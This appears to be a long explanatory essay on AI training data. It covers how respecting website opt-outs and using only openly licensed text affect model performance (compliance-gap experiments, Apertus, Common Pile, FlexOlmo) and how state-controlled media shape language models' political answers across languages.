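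Poor service from AI models is a serious problem for a language that people are trying to revive. Duncan and colleagues count about 71,000 highly proficient speakers of Māori and 190,000 people who can hold a conversation. Many are learners, who might pick up mistakes from a bad model. A community's refusal to share data also affects whose language a model learns, because the remaining text comes from whoever publishes most. In some small languages, that includes state media. Te Hiku warns in *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* that when communities hide knowledge from outsiders, their own people may lose access to it too.

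Te Hiku kept the data and built the tools itself, which avoids much of the problem. Māori speakers get transcription, and Te Hiku decides who else may use the recordings. But this approach depends on money, skilled staff and years of trust, and it doesn't bring good Māori language support to the products most people already use. A licence that let a large company use the recordings only for that purpose could do so, if the community could check that the company kept to it.

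It is also unclear who may decide how Māori language data is used. Te Hiku answers to five northern tribes, and Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that their test favours the northern dialect. A speaker from another region might want every company to have good Māori data, and Te Hiku's licence doesn't stop that person from recording some and giving it away.

A community that refuses to share its recordings today can agree next year, but it can't remove them from a model that has already been trained on them. This is a good reason for Māori speakers, whose numbers are growing, to wait for better terms. The reason is weaker when a language has only a handful of elderly speakers, although they could record now and decide later who may train on the recordings.

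## Models trained only on permitted data

Te Hiku can refuse to hand over its recordings, but the owner of a public website has to rely on developers to respect a refusal. Developers are more likely to do so if it does little harm to their models. Several research groups have measured the effect, which depends heavily on what counts as permission. Leaving out the sites that have opted out removes less than a tenth of the text in a typical web corpus and hardly changes general test scores. Using only openly licensed text removes nearly all of the web, and the resulting models have clear weak spots.

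### The data compliance gap

Fan and colleagues define the data compliance gap as the test score of a model trained on everything minus the score of one trained without opted-out pages. A positive gap means respecting opt-outs makes the model worse.

The team started with FineWeb-Edu, a part of FineWeb selected for its educational content. Using robots.txt files from January 2025, they removed pages from sites that blocked any of 11 AI crawlers or crawlers in general. This included pages that Common Crawl had copied years before the site refused. The corpus lost 8% of its tokens. The researchers then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and gave them ten tests of general knowledge and common sense:

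| Training corpus | Average of ten tests | MMLU | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 42.5 | 32.0 | 52.2 |
| Without refusing sites | 42.8 | 32.0 | 57.5 |
| Without refusing sites or news publishers | 42.6 | 31.8 | 55.2 |

The compliant model averaged 42.8 across the ten tests, slightly better than the unrestricted model's 42.5. But its lead comes entirely from Winogrande, a test with two answer choices per question, where guessing scores about 50%. On the other nine tests, the compliant model averaged 41.1 and the unrestricted model 41.4. Neither difference is large enough to mean much.

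For the last row, the team simulated the whole news industry refusing permission by removing 1,158 news publishers from the compliant corpus. This cut about another 4% of the tokens, but the average score fell by only 0.2 points. Scores also held up on questions about political claims and facts that change over time, where news should help most.

The compliant model did worse in narrower areas. On Pinocchio, a separate benchmark of factual knowledge, it did worse on facts from tables, lists and databases, and on false claims that people had written to fool language models. The researchers suspect that many of the tables come from science and biomedical sites, which often don't allow crawlers, and that training on news articles helps a model handle false claims. Both explanations are plausible, but the team did not test them separately.

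Adding blocked pages had its clearest effect in medicine. The researchers took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of compliant text and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without blocked pages from nine medical sites such as WebMD and Healthline. Adding those pages raised the score on PubMedQA, a test about biomedical research papers, from 61.4 to 63.0, and the score on Pinocchio's health and science questions from 44.5 to 46.9. The PubMedQA gain amounts to eight more correct answers out of 500. In a shorter version of the experiment, with 100 billion tokens in total, adding the medical pages slightly lowered the PubMedQA score.

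Adding blocked news or blocked maths and science pages made no consistent difference. Medicine may have stood out partly because the medical sites supplied more text, around 10 billion tokens, compared with about 1 billion from the news sites and 1.4 billion from the maths and science sites.

### Why other pages make up the loss

Suppose that a fact appears on *n* unrelated pages and that a share *q* of all pages disappears at random. The chance that the corpus loses every page with the fact is *q* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *qⁿ*:

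| Pages that carry the fact | Chance of losing all of them if 8% of pages go | If 50% of pages go |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.64% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.0003% | 3% |

General knowledge exams mostly ask about facts that appear on a great many pages, so an 8% loss barely affects them.

Refusals aren't random, though. If most of the leading publishers in a field refuse, every copy of a finding that only they reported can disappear from the training data. This may have happened in medicine. A fact may also have to appear several times in the data before a model learns it, so losing some copies can matter even if others remain.

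Text from sites that block AI crawlers can also remain in the training data through copies on other sites. Fan and colleagues found New York Times text that remained after filtering because a personal blog had republished an article about a quantum computing laboratory and the entertainment site UNILAD had quoted an opinion piece at length. Some sites that block AI crawlers also republish material themselves, such as Medical Xpress, which carries text from universities and news agencies that also appears elsewhere. After the team removed Medical Xpress, the share of documents that matched its text fell only from 0.702% to 0.637%.

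The compliant model did slightly worse on material specific to the Times. The researchers used an AI model to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the newspaper's articles. The unrestricted model answered 28.9% correctly and the compliant one 27.5%. When the researchers prompted each model with the opening of an article, the longest passage the compliant model reproduced exactly was, on average, about 8% shorter than the unrestricted model's. Opting out therefore gives a publisher some protection against a model reproducing its articles, but even the unrestricted model reproduced little.

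### Apertus

Several of the same researchers helped build Apertus, a much larger model based on this principle. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe how they applied websites' recent opt-outs to older crawls. They ranked websites by how much text each contributed to FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, and selected the top million English sites and the top million in other languages. In January 2025, they collected the robots.txt files of the sites they could still reach. Where a file blocked AI crawlers, they deleted the blocked content from every crawl between 2013 and 2024. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and about 4% of those in other languages.

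This means a site that opts out today can have its old pages removed from the next corpus, which addresses a problem that Common Crawl leaves open. But the Swiss team kept a site's pages if they could not obtain its robots.txt file, and they did not check sites outside the two lists. The historian's site is so small that the team might not have read her refusal.

The team also tried to stop Apertus from reciting the permitted text it was trained on. During pretraining, they used a method called Goldfish loss, leaving about one token in 50 out of the calculation that trains the model to predict text. The model is never trained to produce those tokens, so it tends to diverge from the original when repeating a passage. To test this, the researchers planted public-domain book extracts in the corpus. The method largely prevented recitation, even of extracts that appeared 128 times.

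Apertus trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English. The team compared the base models with others of their time:

| Base model | Average on factual knowledge | MMLU (English) | INCLUDE (44 languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 56.9 | 61.6 | 54.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 | 63.4 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.6 | 71.9 | 53.9 |
| Apertus 70B | 58.9 | 65.2 | 57.0 |
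| OLMo 2 32B | 62.0 | 71.9 | 50.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.7 | 75.9 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72.5 | 83.3 | 69.7 |

The smaller Apertus model beats Meta's Llama of the same size on average. The larger one is disappointing because it scores only two points higher than the smaller one, while Llama gains 13.5 points from a similar increase in size.

Missing data could be part of the reason. A bigger model can remember more rare facts, so removing rare sources can hurt it more. But the team also had a tight schedule and could not work out the best learning rate (which controls how much each batch of text changes a model) for each model size. They did not train a matching 70-billion-parameter model on the unfiltered corpus, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from respecting refusals.

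Among the finished assistants, Apertus 70B averages 54.4 in mathematics and coding, against 74.3 for Llama 3.3 70B, and 61.8 in reasoning and following instructions, against 83.8. Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that most rival models had extra post-training known to improve mathematics and coding, which Apertus had not yet received. The missing post-training explains the gap in those two skills better than the robots.txt filter does, since the small base model was competitive despite the same filter. Apertus translates between German and six written varieties of Romansh, Switzerland's smallest official language, better than Llama 3.3 70B does, probably because of its data choices.

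Apertus 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026 (CSCS, 2026). The developers continued training the existing models, adding 4 trillion tokens for the smaller one and 2 trillion for the larger (Public AI, *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*). EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) lists image and audio input, improved reasoning and better use of software tools among the changes.

The Swiss AI Initiative's project website, *Apertus*, calls its models competitive with top open models of the same size. That is a modest standard, because DeepSeek and Moonshot had released open models with more than 600 billion parameters by mid-2025. Swissinfo's independent assessment, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that the models have passed four million downloads and are closing the gap with rivals, but still struggle to compete because of weaknesses on key tasks. Imanol Schlag, one of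 the project's leaders, told EPFL that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

A model trained only on permitted data can still be good enough for a particular job. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes a test by Artificialy, a company that built a translation tool for the Swiss canton. The smaller Apertus model scored 90%, against 91.4% for Meta's Llama Scout. After Artificialy fine-tuned Apertus on manual translations and human feedback, it reached 94%. This shows that Apertus suits the task, but the company gives no score for a fine-tuned Llama, so we can't conclude that Apertus is the better model.

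### Text that anyone may use

Apertus's developers allowed themselves to use any site that hadn't refused. A stricter developer could use only text whose owners have given everyone permission to use it. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) contains eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, patents, court opinions, old books and Wikipedia.

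To qualify, a work had to be in the public domain or carry a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. That includes the Creative Commons licence used by Wikipedia, but not licences that forbid commercial use or adaptations. The team also left out text generated by language models, because it is unclear whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work.

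Checking licences was difficult because people often repost copyrighted work under an open licence they have no right to grant, a problem called licence laundering. The team therefore dropped several well-known collections whose labels they didn't trust. They also ignored licences that cover only a collection as a whole, such as FineWeb's open licence, because the copyright in each page still belongs to whoever wrote it. For web text, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons notices and then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand. They kept only the sites where the licence covered everything.

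An open licence doesn't prove that the author wanted to help train AI. About 13% of the Common Pile training mix comes from Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, where some contributors tried to delete their answers in protest at the OpenAI deal. Stack Exchange's main site was also among the largest sites that Fan and colleagues removed for blocking AI crawlers. A licence can therefore permit the use of answers that robots.txt bars AI crawlers from collecting.

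Filtering cut the eight terabytes to 1.8, or roughly 460 billion tokens. That is about a thirtieth the size of FineWeb. Patents made up more than a third of what was left. The team used only a quarter of the patents and repeated better sources up to six times to assemble a trillion tokens of training data.

They first tested the mixture by training identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora:

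| Corpus | Average | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile mixture | 40.8 | 29.5 | 39.9 | 65.8 |
| Common Corpus (an earlier open collection) | 37.6 | 27.0 | 33.6 | 61.0 |
| The Pile (includes unlicensed text) | 39.6 | 27.8 | 35.8 | 66.8 |
| FineWeb (mostly unlicensed web text) | 43.7 | 29.1 | 48.2 | 73.4 |

The open mixture matched FineWeb on academic knowledge but scored well below it on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense about everyday situations and physical tasks. Kandpal and colleagues cite research showing that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sport, which the Common Pile mostly lacks. People who write about fixing a bicycle seldom attach an open licence, and hardly any of them would have thought of their posts as valuable training data.

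The team then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma. The version trained on one trillion tokens averaged 54.7 across 11 tests, compared with 53.4 for Meta's original Llama model of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens. Comma was much better at coding but scored 62.6 on HellaSwag, against Llama's 76.2. The version trained on two trillion tokens averaged 57.4, between Llama 2 at 55.8 and a DeepSeek model at 58.8.

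These are good results, but the competing models dated from 2023 and early 2024, and developers have since become better at selecting web text. The comparison with FineWeb is a fairer guide to how much training only on openly licensed text reduces performance, and the open mixture scored about three points lower in that comparison.

Quantity is a bigger obstacle than quality. Alibaba trained Qwen3 8B, which averaged 71.3 on the same tests, on 36 trillion tokens. Reaching that total with the filtered Common Pile would mean repeating it about

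36,000 billion ÷ 460 billion ≈ 78 times.

Some sources had already gone through the two-trillion-token Comma model up to 16 times, and the team thinks this repetition held it back.

The supply of open text is growing, and about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later. Newer collections have mainly added other languages. *The German Commons* (Gienapp and Schlatt, 2025) contains 154.56 billion tokens of openly licensed German. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 billion tokens of Dutch found in no other pretraining corpus, along with about 487 billion tokens of English, code, German and Danish from existing sets. Both are valuable for their languages, but even the larger one, at about 523 billion tokens, is only about 3% of the amount used to train Apertus.

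### Letting owners withdraw later

Owners who permit training on their data normally can't withdraw it once the model exists. In FlexOlmo, a design from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, a separate part of the model is trained on each owner's data, and a developer can later remove that part.

It uses a mixture of experts, a type of model with several parallel blocks, or experts, and a small router that chooses which of them process each token. Developers usually train all the experts together on one pooled corpus. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, train them separately:

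1. The developer trains an ordinary model on public text and gives a copy to each data owner.
2. The owner adds a second expert, which starts as a duplicate of the public one, and trains it on private data. The rest of the public model stays frozen.
3. The owner sends back the new expert and a short list of numbers for the router, but not the data.
4. The developer combines the experts into one model.

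Freezing the public part keeps it the same for every new expert trained alongside it, so the experts can later be combined without having been trained together. In a test with four experts, removing this step lowered the average score from 46.7 to 38.8.

The router's list of numbers, *rᵢ*, starts as a numerical summary of the owner's documents. When the model processes a token, which it represents as another list of numbers *x*, expert *i* gets the score

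*rᵢ · x + bᵢ*.

The dot means multiplying corresponding numbers and adding up the results, so an expert scores highly on text that resembles its owner's data. The term *bᵢ* is a small penalty, so a private expert outscores the public one only if it is a clearly better match. In the full model, the four highest-scoring experts process the token, and higher scores carry more weight in the result.

To withdraw the data, the developer deletes the owner's expert and its *rᵢ*. This is much more reliable than trying to remove data's influence from an ordinary model, because none of the other experts was trained on that data. However, the developer can optionally adjust the router after combining the experts, using public documents that resemble each owner's data. If so, the developer would have to repeat the adjustment without the departing owner to remove every trace.

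The team tested the design with a public model and seven specialised datasets, such as news, Reddit posts and academic papers. The average score rose from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4 for the combined one. Shi and colleagues put the average relative improvement at 41%, but those two averages imply

(52.4 − 42.4) ÷ 42.4 ≈ 24%.

About half of the gain came from mathematics and coding, where the public model was very weak. The MMLU score rose less, by 4.5 points.

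Keeping the data separate still costs something. In the four-expert test, the public model scored 36.9, FlexOlmo 47.8, and a model trained on all the same data together 51.5. FlexOlmo therefore captured

(47.8 − 36.9) ÷ (51.5 − 36.9) ≈ 75%

of the possible gain. The pooled model used about twice as much computing for training. When the team gave it the same amount of computing as FlexOlmo, and so half the data, it scored only 46.3.

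When the researchers removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on unrelated tasks. A newspaper could therefore withdraw its data without much harm to the model's other uses. The developer could also see what the newspaper's data had contributed, which would help in negotiating a fee.

No real newspaper took part, however. The team built all seven datasets to imitate private ones. Each owner's share of the training used 50 billion tokens, nearly 38,000 times what the historian has written, so the method suits large publishers, hospitals and perhaps collecting societies. The combined model also takes more computing to run. A version with three experts needed about 2.5 times as much per answer as an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters.

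Handing over an expert can also reveal some of the data it was trained on. The researchers gave the model the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and had it complete each one ten times. They recovered 0.7% of the documents almost exactly, compared with 0.1% from a public model that was not trained on the data. They recommend that owners of sensitive records use differential privacy, a form of training that limits how much any one record can affect the model.

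Withdrawal works only for data that entered the model through a removable expert. Republished copies of a newspaper's articles may also be in the public part. If a developer releases the full model for download, as the Allen Institute did, anyone with a copy can keep using an expert after its owner withdraws it.

### How far the small gap can be trusted

The best evidence that opt-outs do little harm to model performance is still the experiment by Fan and colleagues, because their models differed only in the training corpus. Its main weakness is that the models were small. Both scored about 20% on CommonsenseQA, which offers five answers to each question. That is no better than guessing, so the test couldn't show a loss from removing sources.

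The small models scored less than 29% on the four-option New York Times questions, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 89.8%. A capable model may have been able to work out some of the answers, but GPT-4o had clearly learned far more of them than the small models had. A model of its size could therefore lose far more by training only on permitted data.

It isn't clear whether the gap grows with longer training. The benefit of training on blocked medical pages rose from 0.6 to 2.4 points on Pinocchio's health and science questions, but the gap across the whole benchmark became less prominent. Chance differences between training runs make such small changes hard to interpret.

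Each model in the main comparison trained on 100 billion tokens, about 2% of the 4.5 trillion in the compliant corpus. The experiment therefore measured the effect of a slightly different mixture of text, not a shortage. A leading developer that already uses most of the good text it can find would have to replace the text it excluded with lower-quality pages, more repetition or synthetic text.

Few sites had refused by January 2025, and even the simulation without news publishers removed only about 12% of tokens in total. The shared opt-out signal, or a few more platforms that refuse by default, could make that share much larger. The effect might not grow in proportion to the share removed. In the simple calculation above, a fact found on five pages is almost certain to remain when 8% of pages are removed, but has a 3% chance of disappearing when half are.

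A convincing test at the scale of the leading models would compare two models with the same design, computing budget and number of training tokens, one trained with data from the refusing sites and one without. The researchers would need to repeat the comparison at several smaller sizes to see whether the gap widens with size, and run some of the smaller pairs more than once to measure chance variation. They would also need to test higher levels of refusal by removing whole groups of sites that might leave together, such as all medical publishers. In one version they should also remove republished copies, since otherwise the result shows only what happens when refusals are easy to get around.

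The tests should include obscure facts, recent events, professional questions and languages with few speakers. The researchers should test the finished assistants as well as the base models, with and without web search. Web search may hide gaps in a model's knowledge, but only if the sites that refused training still allow assistants to look up their pages when answering questions.

Training two models the size of the larger Olmo 3 model, one with the refusing sites and one without, would cost about $5.5 million, and two leading commercial models would cost far more. It would be cheaper to take one partly trained model and finish it both ways, as Fan and colleagues did for medicine. If that model had been trained only on compliant text, the comparison would measure only what the refused pages add late in training, but it would still show whether a frontier model benefits from them.

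## State media in training data

Leaving out sites that opt out of AI training barely changes a model's general test scores, but it can change whose views the corpus contains. Many independent newspapers now block crawlers or charge readers. Governments that control their news media usually want their news read widely, so they publish it free. A government can therefore influence models that it neither owns nor regulates, perhaps without intending to.

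*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, May 2026) provides the most thorough evidence. The ideal experiment, which no outsider can run, would train a leading commercial model twice, with and without the output of state-controlled media. The team instead ran six smaller studies, five of them about China, that follow the text from government offices to chatbot answers.

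### Government scripts on ordinary websites

Chinese newspapers sometimes print articles that the central government has scripted. Waight and colleagues combined 530,694 such articles from 2012 to 2022 with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought, and called the result state-coordinated media. They then searched for wording from this material in the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public corpus made from Common Crawl.

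They compared documents by their five-word sequences, using a measure called cosine similarity. If two documents each contain 100 different sequences and share 20 of them, the similarity is

20 ÷ √(100 × 100) = 0.2,

which was the team's threshold for a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged 86% of them to be copies of each other or of a common source, and the other judged 95% to be.

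About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, depending on the name or term. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

The paper reports that documents matching state-coordinated text were 41 times as numerous as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison is lopsided because it counts state text wherever it appears but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When the team searched for Wikipedia passages in the same way, 0.13% of documents matched, so state-coordinated text was about 12 times as common as Wikipedia text.

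Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten domains with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a site for reading fiction. Most matching pages shared a few passages of official wording rather than reprinting a full text. A developer who excluded every Chinese government and news site would therefore leave most of this text in the data, just as Fan and colleagues' filter missed New York Times articles on other sites.

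### Commercial models know the phrases

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training corpora, so the second study looked for traces of the text in their models. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words typical of state-coordinated media, and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and asked it to continue. A phrase counted as memorised if changing fewer than 40% of the characters would turn the model's ending into the real one.

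The five models, from the GPT and Claude families, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as high as their rate for ordinary web phrases. The team estimated that the state phrases were, if anything, less predictable than the others, which suggests that the result isn't simply due to political slogans being easier to guess.

The models reproduced official slogans, which is good evidence that their training data contained the official wording. It is weaker evidence that the data contained whole government-scripted articles, since foreign newspapers and student essays quote the same slogans. The researchers also tested longer random passages from scripted articles, and the models reproduced some of them.

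### What extra training did to Llama

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese. They made three versions, each with up to 64,000 additional Chinese documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, on similar topics and from the same years
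- ordinary web pages from CulturaX, with state-coordinated text removed.

They fine-tuned every version on the same English instructions and asked it 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o then compared each answer with the original model's and chose the one more favourable to China.

After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave the more favourable answer in almost 80% of comparisons in Chinese. A result of 50% would mean no difference. The other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, but by less.

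One question was whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both answered that it was. The version trained on scripted news called China a democratic country.

The comparison between the three versions is the strongest part of the study. Ordinary Chinese web pages did not have the same effect as the scripts, which suggests that the result isn't due to Chinese writing in general being kinder to China. The choice of news topics probably doesn't explain it either, because the unscripted articles did not match the scripts.

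The size of the effect is less informative, because Llama had learned from relatively little Chinese before and saw the new documents last, when training text tends to have more influence. In a commercial corpus, scripted text would be mixed with vast amounts of other material. The effect also shrank when the team translated the fine-tuning instructions into Chinese. Post-training in the language of the question can therefore offset some of what a model learned in pretraining, and commercial developers do far more post-training than the team did.

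Training on Chinese text also changed answers in other languages, including English. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many written characters with simplified Chinese, and weaker in Korean. If models learn a government's wording mainly in its own language, their descriptions of that government should vary with the language of the question.

### The same question in Chinese and English

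The fourth study asked commercial models the same political questions in both languages. The researchers translated the answers so that each pair was in one language, to hide which answer came from which prompt. Nine research assistants then chose the answer in each pair that reflected better on its subject. For GPT-3.5, they picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time when the question was about China, and 52.8% of the time when it wasn't.

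The team used AI judges to test more models on a larger set of questions:

| Model | Chinese prompt gave the answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

In both families, the larger model had the larger gap. Several models were also kinder to Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese.

These percentages measure how often one answer beat the other, but not by how much. They also don't show which answer was more accurate, since English-language media have their own slants and an English answer could be unfairly harsh. The study shows that two people can ask the same chatbot about the same leader and get different impressions without either knowing it.

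A fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. Such questions are a small part of what people ask. In a public collection of 122,958 Chinese-language ChatGPT conversations, the researchers estimated that 1.7% concerned Chinese politics. About 30% of those sought information or an opinion, which works out at

0.017 × 0.30 ≈ 0.5%

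of all the conversations. Nearly half of the political ones asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay, so any slant could also spread through text that people publish under their own names.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

China might be a special case, so the sixth study covered 37 other countries, ranging from Norway and Finland to Vietnam and Turkmenistan. At least 70% of the speakers of each country's national language live there, so its media are a likely source of the text about its politics. The researchers asked GPT and Claude models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language.

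The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its own language was the more favourable one. In countries with the freest press, there was little difference, or the answer in the local language was slightly more critical.

A correlation like this has many possible causes, and Waight and colleagues checked several of them:

| Rival explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Models are more positive about everything in some languages | Ask about the United States and China instead | The pattern mostly disappeared, though languages of less free countries were somewhat kinder to China |
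| English is an unusual language to compare with | Use Spanish or Chinese instead | Similar, except for Claude Sonnet compared with Chinese |
| The AI judge is biased | Change the judge in this study, and correct the China results using human ratings | Little change |

Other explanations are harder to rule out. Turkmen and Tajik have much less text online than Norwegian, so a model might rely on bland official descriptions because it has little else to use. Developers may also do less post-training in those languages. The researchers concede that each of their six studies has other, possibly more benign, explanations, but they argue that state control of the media best fits all six. The Llama experiment makes that convincing for China. It is plausible for the other countries, but has been tested much less directly there.

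The studies also can't separate the effect of what governments publish from the effect of what they suppress. A state that controls the press adds favourable articles and prevents critical ones. Developers could filter out some of the official wording, but filtering can't restore the missing criticism.

Waight and colleagues also ran a smaller test on national vaccination schedules, which suggested that public health bodies influence models in the same way as propaganda. They expect an institution to have the most influence if it publishes a great deal on a subject, repeats the same wording, and writes in a language that has little other text and few speakers outside the country. These conditions could also help a health ministry spread accurate advice.

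### The results for newer models

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and by the time it appeared the companies had essentially retired the models in it. The researchers explain in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that they therefore repeated their analyses on newer ones. Messing (2026), one of the co-authors, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers in the local language. Squaring it gives

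(−0.89)² ≈ 0.79,

so a straight-line relationship with press freedom would account for about 79% of the variation between countries. That is a remarkably close fit for social data, although it brings the researchers no closer to the cause.

The newer models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team's *Model Audit* found that every commercial model tested was still more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* describes some changes in method. Six AI judges assessed most of the new models, and the team now dropped questions a model refused to answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5%, so their results are based on rather different sets of questions.

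Messing also reports that newer models have memorised far more of the state phrases. Some of that increase may come from changes in the test. *Memorization Evidence* states that the new models were told to continue the text without comment and could write up to 256 tokens, while the old ones were limited to 64. The scoring now accepts a match anywhere in the answer, so longer answers have more chances to match. Comparing state phrases with ordinary web phrases within one model avoids this problem, and the state phrases still scored at least as high.

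A comparison between languages can also miss a model that favours a government in both. The team's *Cross-Model Audit* deals with this by ranking every combination of model and language on one scale. It uses the Bradley–Terry method, which gives each combination a strength, *s*, chosen to fit the judges' decisions. The chance that *A*'s answer is judged more favourable than *B*'s is

*s*ₐ ÷ (*s*ₐ + *s*ᵦ),

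so a combination with a strength of 3 would beat one with a strength of 1 in 75% of comparisons. DeepSeek V4 Pro came first for favourability to China in both languages, and Messing found official slogans in its English answers. Its Chinese and English answers differ little, but that doesn't make it neutral.

An earlier DeepSeek model, R1, was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of the original paper's questions. Chinese regulators have direct power over DeepSeek, which probably explains much of the difference, though the two models' training data may differ too. Regulating a developer can evidently give a government more influence over a model's answers than only publishing text.

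### How refusals change the balance

Li and colleagues measured how much text governments supply to public training corpora by extracting state media articles from the FineWeb collections. They found 118 million, covering 136 countries and 114 languages. "State media" here includes editorially independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, and outlets whose content a government controls. The researchers identified these outlets using State Media Monitor, a database that rates outlets on funding, ownership and editorial control.

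Among state media pages in the English crawls, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Most of the increase came in 2016, when the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled, and in late 2024, when the number from independent outlets fell several-fold while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. Li and colleagues attribute the 2024 drop to publishers blocking crawlers, but they inferred this from page counts, so changes in how Common Crawl selects pages could also have contributed.

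The 93% figure is easy to misread, because state media of all kinds made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025. Multiplying the shares shows what changed:

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All state media | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets | 0.22% | 0.01% |

State-controlled outlets' share of the English web crawl grew by only about a quarter, while the share from independent public broadcasters fell by about 94%. For models trained on these crawls, the main change in the English data is therefore the loss of text from public broadcasters, which used to supply more text than the controlled outlets.

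The labels also affect these figures. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year. In 2025 the database moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Europe, from independent to controlled. This matters because the United States has more English pages in the collection than any other country. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82% instead. The independent outlets' share of all pages still drops by about 86%, so the reclassification changes the size of the shift but not its direction. The "controlled" category is also broad, and includes Qatar's Al Jazeera and all the state media of Singapore and South Africa in the collection.

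Private newspapers are outside this count, but they have been refusing AI crawlers too. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn et al., 2026) compared the robots.txt files of reputable news sites with those of sites known for misinformation. It found that 60% of the reputable sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In September 2023, 23% of the reputable sites did.

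Suppose that a corpus has nine reputable news pages for every page of misinformation, and that every site that blocks any AI crawler disappears from it. Out of 100 pages, 36 reputable ones and about nine misleading ones would remain. Misinformation would make up

9.1 ÷ (36 + 9.1) ≈ 20%

of the news pages, double its original share. This is close to a worst case. Many sites block only some crawlers, old copies stay in the archives, and developers can filter out unreliable sites or license articles from publishers that refuse crawling.

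No one has shown that publishers' refusals to let AI companies train on their articles have made a commercial model's politics worse. Fan and colleagues' small models did about as well on political claims when trained without news publishers' articles, but a test of factual accuracy won't necessarily show whose description of a government a model repeats. The risk seems real enough for publishers to consider, although it would be unreasonable to expect a newspaper to give away its articles to offset those a government can afford to give away.

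### Where governments write much of the web

State media supply much more of the text in some smaller languages. Li and colleagues calculated these shares from multilingual crawls running from 2013 to mid-2024:

| Language | Share of pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
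| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

Controlled outlets thus wrote at least 10% of the Uyghur pages. The share could be higher, because some outlets have no rating. It may also include text from outside the Chinese government, because the controlled category now includes American-funded broadcasters such as Radio Free Asia, which has had a Uyghur service.

The Uyghur collection has only about 166,000 pages, compared with 636 million in Chinese. A publisher that added 10,000 articles would supply about 6% of the enlarged Uyghur collection but less than 0.002% of the Chinese one. Small public broadcasters can also have unusual influence when a language's collection is small. The Māori state media pages all came from outlets rated independent, and they are probably useful for teaching a model good Māori.

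The Chinese figure looks hard to reconcile with the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found, but the two studies used different corpora and methods. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight's team searched for official wording anywhere in the corpus. If most copies are on other sites, as they were in CulturaX, the shares in the table understate how far governments' words have spread.

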